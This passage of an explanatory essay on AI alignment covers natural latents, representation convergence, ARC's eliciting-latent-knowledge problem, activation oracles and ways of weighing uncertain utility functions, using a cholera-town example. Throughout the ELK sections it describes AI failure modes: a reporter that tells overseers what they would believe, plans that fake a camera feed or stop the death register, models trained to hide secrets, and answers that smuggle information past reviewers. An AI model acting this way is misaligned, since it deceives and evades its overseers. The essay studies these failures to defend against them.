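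The proof is easiest to follow when the conditions hold exactly. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because his latent mediates between them. Either one still determines Alice's latent, so the values computed from X₁ and X₂ always agree. But two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

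If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other. The two agents then have the same concept under different names.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially mediates because X₂ can't add any information about X₁ once X₁ is known. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

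A real AI is unlikely to explain the world by memorising half of its data, so a weaker condition might be enough in practice. But someone would then have to show which kinds of latent variable the AI uses.

### An example with coins

Real concepts satisfy the two conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know Bob's latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one of the observables. With two observables, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once you know Bob's is at most

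ε_med + 2ε_red

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether most flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The coin's bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med is 0.

The median is nearly redundant. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will have the same median, so Carol can usually work out the first batch's median from the second batch. Averaged over all biases, her remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, down from one bit before she sees any flips. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

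This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

The median is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time almost always have the same median, but they produce very different batches. You can therefore calculate the median from the bias, but not the reverse. Translation needs the first calculation, because a person's concepts are often cruder than the AI's. A redundant crude concept can be calculated from any finer one that mediates.

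### Where the guarantee runs out

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose that contaminated water raises a person's chance of falling ill from 5% to 50%. Contamination explains why two neighbours who share a pump tend to fall ill together, but neither neighbour's health is enough to show whether the water is contaminated. If the two observables are instead the health of a thousand people in each of two streets, you can tell almost with certainty from either street. Natural latents tend to appear where many parts of the world carry the same information. A grief that someone hides from everybody may matter a great deal, but it leaves few traces and so may have no natural latent.

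The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but only about X₁ and X₂, which they can choose. The council and the AI presumably both expect the burial register to match the number of new graves. Either gives the death toll, so the AI can find the council's concept of deaths in its own model. Two people in the same street usually report the same smell, so the AI can find the concept of smell too.

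Foul air is a harder case. Suppose smells and sickness have always occurred together in this town because sewage caused both. Let X₁ be whether the streets smell and X₂ be whether people are falling ill. The council can infer from either one whether the air is foul, and once it knows that, it can learn nothing more about one from the other. Foul air is therefore a natural latent over the town's records. An AI that has the same records but explains them by sewage can translate the concept perfectly, because the air is foul whenever sewage is present.

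The AI then considers burning tar. It predicts that the smell will go but the sickness will stay, so X₁ indicates clear air and X₂ indicates foul air. The council expects both the smell and the sickness to improve. The two agents no longer make the same predictions, and foul air is no longer redundant, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The theorem applies to a fixed set of probabilities, and the AI's actions change those probabilities. The guarantee therefore fails where the AI knows better than the council what an action will do, and that better knowledge was the reason for attempting translation.

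The theorem also doesn't determine which of the two maps for foul air in the previous section captures what the council objects to. Smell is roughly a natural latent over different people's reports of what they smell. Contamination is roughly a natural latent over the health of residents on different streets that share a pump. Both are good concepts with clear counterparts in the AI's model.

A translation can also leave out the part of a concept that people care about. Suppose a family believes that a ghost slams their doors and blows out their candles, while the AI knows that the wind does both. If the family predicts these events from the ghost's presence as well as the AI predicts them from the wind, the AI can translate "the ghost is here" as "the wind is blowing". But the family cares about whether the ghost is happy, and nothing about the wind corresponds to that, because the ghost's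 happiness doesn't help them predict anything.

### Friendship, honesty and chairs

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, complains that work on natural latents relies on too few examples. Wentworth and Lorell often discuss gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss values such as friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although discussions of AI alignment are often about these. The post also objects to how loosely the work connects its mathematics to its examples.

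Its remedy is a standard list of concepts for testing each new piece of theory, as programmers run a set of tests on new code. The first version includes balls in general, one particular ball, oranges, a volume of gas, dogs in general, one particular dog, monogamy and consciousness. The post proposes this list but doesn't yet work through it, so it doesn't show whether monogamy is a natural latent, or over which observables.

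Readers suggested harder cases. One reader proposed honesty and gave the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home as food. We wouldn't normally call the person who set the trap dishonest, perhaps because honesty applies only between agents that communicate as rough equals. The reader worried that an AI much more intelligent than people might then see no dishonesty in deceiving them.

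Another reader argued that words such as "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" contain a judgement of whether something is good or bad. An ambush in war is deceptive, but people who think the ambush justified hesitate to call it dishonest. If that is right, two agents could predict the world equally well and still disagree about which acts to call "dishonest", because they want different things.

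Even "chair" may be a less natural concept than it seems. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them, so an agent that never sits might not group them together. An AI that has to predict people has a reason to group them, because people talk about chairs and look for them when they are tired. For the same reason, it would learn what people call honest. But people call a successful liar honest, so an AI that learned only how people use the word would have the wrong concept.

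### Whether different models form the same concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the idea that many kinds of mind in the same environment will form roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this for natural latents, which they present as intuitions without proof. A natural latent contains the least information that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one from the other will tend to store it. It also contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ each reveal separately, so a system that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it.

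Researchers can look for such convergence by comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and gives similar embeddings to inputs it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks by finding, for each picture, the k pictures with the closest embeddings in each network. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

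Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks largely agreed on which images were neighbours, while the weaker models varied more. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The researchers proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named this model after Plato's ideal forms.

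The match between language and vision reached only 0.16, however, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten if k is 10. Chance would give about 0.01 with a thousand pictures, so the networks do share something. But Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument for convergence also assumes that each kind of observation captures everything about an event. Captions don't do this, although more detailed captions did match the pictures better. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and φ would have to translate commitments like this one. They add that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce convergence on human-like concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

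Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator that converts embeddings from one text model into those of another. It learned from a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding there and back should also return the original, a requirement similar to de Blanc's, and texts with similar embeddings before translation should still have similar embeddings afterwards.

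To test the translator, the researchers checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to the embedding of any other text in the batch. Each batch contained 8,192 texts, or 800 for the tweets.

| Test | Correct matches, worst to best pair of models |
|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| To and from CLIP, a model of pictures and text | 0–72% |

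The first row is impressive because comparing embeddings without translation gives almost no correct matches between models built on different base networks. (Three of the five text models shared a base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation.) The medical records are a better guide to how a map for human values might behave, because they differ from the Wikipedia-based questions and answers the translator was trained on. For half of the pairs with different base networks, the translator matched 12% or fewer of the records correctly. That is still about a thousand times better than chance, but Taylor's φ has to be right about futures unlike anything in its training data.

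The method is also fragile. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the main parts of the training, correct matches for the pair they tested fell from 91% to zero. Training is unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. All of these models learned from human writing, so they may be similar only because they learned the same languages from similar texts.

Several papers from 2026 question what such similarity means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that two models can have similar internal structures without representing the same thing. It connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a frog snaps at both flies and small black pellets, its internal signal might mean "fly" or "fly or pellet". The council's concept of foul air is ambiguous in the same way.

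The paper adds that Gröger and colleagues challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that better models tend to have more similar representations, but finds no consensus on what they are converging to. It also argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, since an embedding depends on the input as well as the network.

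### Comparing models with people

Even if all AI systems shared the same concepts, those concepts could still differ from ours. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, looked for differences at the edges of ordinary categories. A model can answer "Is a car a vehicle?" by recalling its training text, so they also asked questions that people rarely write about, such as "Is an olive a vehicle?" They took the objects and categories from a classic psychological study by Rosch and Mervis, paired the objects with both the right and the wrong categories, and asked people the same questions.

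Some models counted "words" as vehicles or clothing, several vegetables as fruit, and objects from other categories as weapons. Some of the vegetables may be fruit to a botanist. An odd answer to an unusual question doesn't prove that a model would act on it, but Rane and colleagues also report that these mismatches lead to problematic behaviour in other tasks. The edges of a concept matter especially for an AI that searches widely, because the highest-scoring plan may well lie there.

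Moral concepts are harder to compare, since people disagree about them too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports on probes for six kinds of moral concern in open language models: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models represented the six as distinct but related. Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory behind the list, predicts that they fall into two groups, one about protecting individuals and one about binding communities. The study found no evidence of this division, but it could hardly have done so. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one-in-ten chance of being a coincidence. The results suggest that language models can tell these values apart, which is necessary but far from sufficient for translating them.

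Training can bring some of a model's concepts closer to ours. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that when its researchers aligned models with human knowledge, the models' representations of two dogs moved closer together, while those of an owl and a truck moved apart. This works for categories people can judge, so it wouldn't settle what the council means by foul air.

An AI that ignores such differences can also infer the wrong values in the first place, as when it concludes that the council likes smoke. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated walkers in small mazes with shortcuts. In the difficult case, the walker didn't understand the shortcuts and so couldn't always reach the goal it preferred. An algorithm that inferred only preferences concluded with great confidence that this walker preferred the other goal.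 A second algorithm got the preference right because it also inferred whether each walker understood the shortcuts. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% identified the true preference in the difficult case and 98–99% in the three easier ones. Their judgements correlated more strongly with the second algorithm (0.97) than with the first (0.76), though each correlation rests on only four scenarios.

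### Teaching people the AI's concepts

If a person has no counterpart for one of the AI's concepts, the AI's designers could try to teach them the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with concepts from AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero didn't learn from human games, it would be expected to share human players' concepts only where they help to win.

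Researchers developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero, including some that seemed to go beyond human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

This supports Christiano's hope that people can come to understand what an AI understands. But the study was small, its players were exceptional, and some of their improvement might have come from practice. Chess also avoids much of the pointers problem, since the grandmasters and AlphaZero agree completely about the pieces, the rules and what counts as winning. The council, by contrast, would have to learn that bacteria exist and that its theory of disease is wrong. If it did, it could tell the AI separately how much it minds smells and how much it minds disease, and the AI would no longer have to work out which of them the council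 had meant by foul air.

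## Training a system to translate what the AI knows

If nobody can write down the map between the two models, designers could train a system to learn it from examples. People would ask questions in their own words, and the system would answer from the AI's internal state. The council could then ask how many people a plan would kill, without needing to know how the AI represents bacteria or drains.

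In 2015, Christiano doubted that matching concepts between world models would help with inferring people's goals. Six years later, he helped make this matching a research problem of its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines latent knowledge as facts that an AI uses in its predictions but doesn't report. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

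### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, uses a camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

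The camera has the same weakness as the council's register. The highest-rated actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the lens. But the predictor must represent the fake or the screen somewhere in its calculations to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

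The obvious way to train a reporter is to use situations so simple that people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that bear on the question and translates them. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
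- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

In the cholera example, the register plays the same role as the camera. The council trusts it and takes a blank register to mean that nobody has died. Suppose designers train the reporter on the first three plans below, and the AI later considers the fourth.

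| Plan | Deaths per thousand, AI model | Register | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn tar | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Close the pump | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flush cesspools | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Burn tar, stop recording deaths | 30 | blank | 30 | 0 |

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss. More examples of this kind wouldn't separate them, because a reporter that copies the council's reasoning gets every case right that the council can label correctly from what it sees. Mistaken labels favour the human simulator. If the council labels 1,000 cases and a misleading register fools it in ten, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

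ARC studies such methods through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training would produce a human simulator. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, so the counterexamples don't show that it would usually fail. ARC sets this standard because a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

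### Three proposals and their counterexamples

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what actually happened. A reporter that copies the observers' conclusions gets answers wrong when the observers are fooled.

The breaker's reply is a reporter that reasons within the human model better than any one observer. If people could think of 100 ways to attack the camera's software, this reporter checks for all 100. It matches the operator's labels, but it misses an attack that depends on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. But Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to predict may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than helping people understand them, so the predictor could still use physics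 that the operator doesn't understand.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and asking in deployment for the answer that would suit an ideal evaluator. The same doubt applies, because the model could learn from the improving evaluators to aim either at the truth or at what the best-informed person would believe.

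A second proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may calculate that a robber takes the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show. The direct translator can answer after the first step, while the human simulator needs the predicted video. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on later stages of the calculation.

This fails when the AI can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. People are then certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer "safe" earlier than the direct translator.

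The third proposal came from a public contest. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Some entrants noticed that when two futures produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer for both. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state.

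ARC replied that a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random-looking ones. Suppose a person watching the video would think the diamond was 90% likely to be safe. The reporter scrambles the state into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "safe" if the number is below 0.9. Its answers now vary, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is safe. Out of 1,000 futures with that video, 100 of which involve a theft, it would report about 10 of the thefts and raise about 90 false alarms.

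### Why a severe mismatch is the hard case

If the predictor represents diamonds roughly as people do, the direct translator can be short and fast, whereas the human simulator has to contain a model of a person. Designers could then penalise long or slow reporters and expect to get the direct translator.

But translation takes more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. Suppose that simulating a person takes 10¹² operations per question, and that translation takes one operation for each variable it reads and has to read a tenth of the predictor's variables. Once the predictor has more than 10¹³ variables, simulation takes fewer operations than translation, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

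According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the problem is hardest when, among other things, the translation can be arbitrarily complex, each human concept depends on a fixed share of an enormous predictor, and simulating a person stays easy. Natural latents don't remove this difficulty, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit its length.

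Christiano and colleagues think a clean mismatch, such as one between objects and atoms, is useful to picture but unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which much of the network's calculation doesn't correspond to anything people would call a concept. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. Its state would contain no obvious variable for whether a particular person was content, but it could still predict what that person would say.

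Even so, they were hopeful. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

A logician could object that training a reporter on labelled answers is the wrong kind of search. The labels are a set of sentences, and training looks for an interpretation that makes them true, where an interpretation assigns words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor. Usually many interpretations do. Suppose the predictor has a billion yes-or-no features that behave like independent coin tosses. After 20 labelled answers, about 950 features would still match every label by chance. Forty answers would probably eliminate all of these, but if the reporter can also check whether an odd number of any three features are "yes", about 150 trillion such combinations would still match all 40 answers.

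Enough labels would remove these accidents, but the reporter could still work out what the council would say and then assign the words meanings that make those answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could therefore translate with perfect consistency and still give the words the wrong meanings.

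One answer is to train the reporter on the work of people who study how neural networks compute, since they examine what each part of the predictor does as well as whether the answer is plausible. The reporter would then reproduce those people's mistakes, but it would have to use the predictor's structure.

### Finding what a model knows but doesn't say

Researchers can test parts of this on language models, whose *activations*, the numbers computed at each layer, are open to inspection. An early method, contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, needs no labels. It turns a question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looks for a pattern in the activations that gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋. Training makes this sum small:

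(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second rules out the useless solution of giving each a probability of one half. *Split Personality Training* (2026) credits this line of work with showing that models encode the truth internally even when their answers are unreliable.

Properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. If the council has an opinion on every question, it agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, so "the council would agree" also brings the sum to zero. The method avoids copying people's labels, but it can still find what people believe. *MechELK* (2026) adds that the method performs poorly on multi-step reasoning. That paper's own method reportedly identifies hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. This figure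 doesn't measure how often it would find knowledge that wasn't there.

In a more controlled study in 2024, Mallen and Belrose examined "quirky" models, which were trained to give systematically wrong answers, and found that linear probes of the models' activations could recover the right ones. So a model can learn to say false things while keeping the information it would need to say true ones. But the researchers already knew the right answers, so their result can't show whether a probe would work for a fact that nobody could label.

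### Models that describe activations in words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them, whereas a probe answers one question fixed in advance. The training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

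They tested these oracles on models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. Some of these models give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. For models that follow a hidden instruction written in code, the figures were 59% and 52%.

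Another test checked whether the oracles could do more than reconstruct the model's prompt. The researchers taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. With open models, the oracles correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the special training. With Claude Haiku 3.5 they reached 35%, but the extra kinds of training data made no clear difference there.

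Information can therefore pass from one model's weights into another model's words. But the oracles often guess wrong, and because nobody trained them to express doubt, they tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Researchers can also learn the secrets without reading the activations. Cywiński and colleagues' most effective techniques involved starting a reply for the model, for instance with "The secret is", and letting the model finish it. On two of the three types of secret, the oracles matched or beat the best method that didn't read activations.

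*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle further on activations from secret-keeping models can give it blind spots for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could be falsely reassured when it didn't mention a concept.

All these secrets were things people have words for, such as "moon" or a favourite food. An oracle also learns from questions with known answers, so harder questions raise ARC's original problem. The oracle may report what the activations mean, or only what a person would expect them to mean.

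Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, use a different test of success. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the words carry information, even if no person could have labelled the activation. Entrants in ARC's contest had proposed a similar method, which rewarded a reporter if a second AI could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations. ARC's counterexample was that the reporter could encode the information in its phrasing, or in details that people couldn't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. The description could then be false when read as English and still allow an excellent reconstruction.

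### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a second network. They measured how a small change in a model's activations at one layer would alter what it says, at once or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The average is a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, their "Jacobian lens" gives a score to every word (strictly, every token) in the vocabulary:

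lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here "norm" rescales the activation, W is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation makes the model most likely to output, on average across many contexts.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with the "ant" part, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe may find information that the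 model never uses.

Other tests show that the lens misses some of the information a model uses. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, but the lens showed numbers only when somebody asked how long the line was. A model can evidently use a fact without holding it in the form it uses for speech, and an AI could plan around a fact in the same way.

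The parts of an activation that correspond to words account for at most 10% of its variance. That leaves plenty of room for content the lens misses, though variance doesn't measure knowledge, so it doesn't follow that words can't express 90% of what the model knows. The lens detects only concepts that have a single token for a name, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. Sometimes the top words make no sense, which might well be how a concept that people lack would appear. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these cases are noise, concepts without short names, or real content that they fail to recognise.

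Even a sensible word needs interpreting. An AI that had learned to write from the council's records might be disposed to say "foul" whenever it represented sewage, because the council would use that word. The lens would correctly output "foul", but this wouldn't show whether the council objects to the smell or to the disease.

### Showing people the consequences of a plan

Suppose one of these methods produced a direct translator. Before carrying out a plan, the AI could predict its results, and the reporter could describe them in terms the council understands. For the plan to burn tar and stop recording deaths, the council would see 30 deaths per thousand and score the plan −30, no better than burning tar with the register open. The council would still prefer burning tar to closing the pump, but it might reconsider after comparing the 26 extra deaths with the smell.

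Christiano and colleagues suggest that people ask whether the future looks good and also why it does. If people look healthy on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works. The alternatives include a screen showing a film, actors hired to look happy, and tiny computers controlling people's neurons. People wouldn't need to understand the alternative, because the reporter could tell them that the cause was beyond their understanding, and they would know to reject the plan.

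Taylor worried that a bad translation would also mislead the people checking it, and that worry applies here. If the register of deaths were closed, a human simulator would report that no one in the town was dying, and the council would approve.

Even an honest reporter would have trouble with confused concepts. Christiano and colleagues discuss the theory that miasma, or bad air, causes disease. If ten guests fell ill after a party and believers in the theory would blame miasma, the researchers would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes such outbreaks. If someone had poisoned the guests one by one, it should say that miasma was absent. This favours translating "foul air" as whatever carries the disease. Under that translation, closing the pump scores −4. But the researchers wouldn't count a different answer as a failure, because the believers' idea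 of miasma is too vague for there to be a definite answer. They aim only for correct answers to questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. The council could rely on the reporter for deaths and smells, but it would have to decide for itself why it objected to foul air.

The check also misses whatever people don't ask about. Suppose the AI proposes to bring clean water from the hills through lead pipes. The council asks about deaths this year and about smells, hears to expect 4 deaths per thousand and no smell, and gives the plan its best score yet, −4. Nobody asks whether the town's children will learn more slowly, because nobody connects that with pipes. The council could at least have understood that question. Christiano and colleagues accept that the reporter may say nothing about events beyond people's understanding. They think that people who stay safe and have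 room to become wiser can leave such questions to their future selves.

Finally, a review that catches nearly every bad plan may not be enough if the AI proposes many bad plans. Suppose that 99 of every 100 plans contain a hidden disaster, and that the review catches 99% of these and never rejects a good plan. On average, one good plan and about one disastrous plan pass, so an approved plan has only about a 50% chance of being good. The odds get worse if the AI searches for plans that will pass, as with siren worlds. The council would be safer if it used the review to veto a few plans that the AI had chosen on other grounds, instead of making approval a score for the AI to maximise.

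## Acting under uncertain or changing values

Even if an honest reporter told the council what each plan would do, the AI would still need to know how much the council minds each result. Several utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, so a careful AI would assign a probability to each one. It could also assign probabilities to candidate maps φ, because each map produces a different U_AI.

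Suppose the list has two entries. U_smell is the council's utility function with "foul air" read as smell, and U_deaths counts only deaths. With the AI's forecasts, the scores are:

| Action | U_smell | U_deaths | Average at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn tar | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Close the pump | −44 | −4 | −24 |
| Flush cesspools | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Do nothing | −70 | −30 | −50 |

The obvious rule is to pick the action with the highest average score. If p is the probability of U_deaths, burning tar scores −30 whatever p is, and closing the pump scores −44 + 40p. The AI therefore closes the pump when p is above 0.35.

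### Why the average needs a common scale

Multiplying U_smell by ten doesn't change how it ranks actions or gambles, so it still describes the same council. But the AI now closes the pump only when p is above 0.84. At p = 0.5, it would have closed the pump before the change but would burn tar after it.

We can't tell from the council's behaviour which version is right. The exponential behaviour model doesn't help, because multiplying the utility function by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

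*Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) shows that a candidate utility function's probability and scale affect what the AI does only through their product. The paper rescales each function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. A candidate's *loudness* is its probability times its original range, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. Maximising the probability-weighted average of the original functions is the same as maximising the loudness-weighted average of the rescaled ones.

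Over these four actions, U_smell has a range of 40 and U_deaths a range of 56. If each has a probability of 50%, the loudness of U_deaths is 56/(40 + 56), or about 0.58. Multiplying U_smell by ten lowers this to 56/(400 + 56), or about 0.12. In both versions, the AI closes the pump when the loudness of U_deaths is above 0.43.

Both functions in this example have a natural common scale because they count each death per thousand as one point. Fallenstein and Stiennon mention an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill that intuition often supports such comparisons. They doubt that it always does, especially when an AI is learning another agent's utility function, which may be no more than a summary of that agent's choices. We could also match the candidates on something other than deaths. If a third candidate treats foul air as equal to ten deaths, we could write it with 1 point per death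 and 10 for foul air, or with 4 points per death and 40 for foul air. The first version matches U_smell on deaths and the second matches it on smell, but the second gives the candidate four times as much weight.

### Choosing a scale, or doing without one

Several rules set the scale automatically or try to avoid needing one. They give different answers in the cholera example:

| Rule | When the AI closes the pump |
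|---|---|
| Average of the original numbers | p above 0.35 |
| Equal ranges over the four actions | p above 0.43 |
| The same, with flushing off the list | p above 0.26 |
| Equal ranges over all possible outcomes | p above 0.34 |
| Equal variances over the four actions | p above 0.41 |
| The same, with tar split into ten near-identical actions | p above 0.32 |
| Maximin on the original numbers | never |
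| Maximin after equalising the ranges | always |
| Nash bargaining, with doing nothing as the fallback | always |

Equalising the ranges gives each candidate the same distance between its best and worst scores. The trouble is that this distance depends on what is on the list. Flushing the cesspools is a bad action under both candidates, yet removing it can change the AI's choice between the other actions. Taking the range over all possible outcomes avoids this, but then the scale depends on the worst outcome anyone can imagine. (The figure in the table allows any death toll from none to everybody, with clear or foul air.)

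Equalising the variances uses all the scores instead of only the two extremes. The result depends on how the designers count the options. For example, describing the same tar-burning in ten slightly different ways lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.32.

Maximin judges each action by its lowest score under any candidate. On the original numbers, that score is −30 for burning tar and −44 for closing the pump, so the AI burns tar even if it is 99% sure the council cares only about deaths. Taylor thought some variant of this rule might work as a cautious way to act on uncertain values. But maximin also needs a common scale, and a common zero as well. After we equalise the ranges, the lowest scores are 0.54 for burning tar and 0.65 for closing the pump, so the AI closes the pump even if it is 99% sure the council minds the smell.

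A commenter on Taylor's post suggested imagining a group of agents, each with one of the candidate utility functions, and applying the Nash bargaining solution. This solution chooses the option, or lottery between options, that maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If nothing is done when they fail to agree, burning tar gains 40 points under U_smell but none under U_deaths, so the product is zero. Closing the pump gains 26 under each, so the product is 676, and no lottery does better. Multiplying U_smell by ten doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies every product by ten.

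The weakness of this bargaining rule is that its result depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the imaginary agents fail to agree. If the fallback is the council's usual mix of burning tar and doing nothing, closing the pump is 6 points worse than the fallback under U_smell. The best bargain is then a lottery with a 71% chance of burning tar and a 29% chance of closing the pump. The basic rule also ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely candidate can block every action. If one candidate ranks doing nothing above every other action, no action gives all the imaginary agents a gain.

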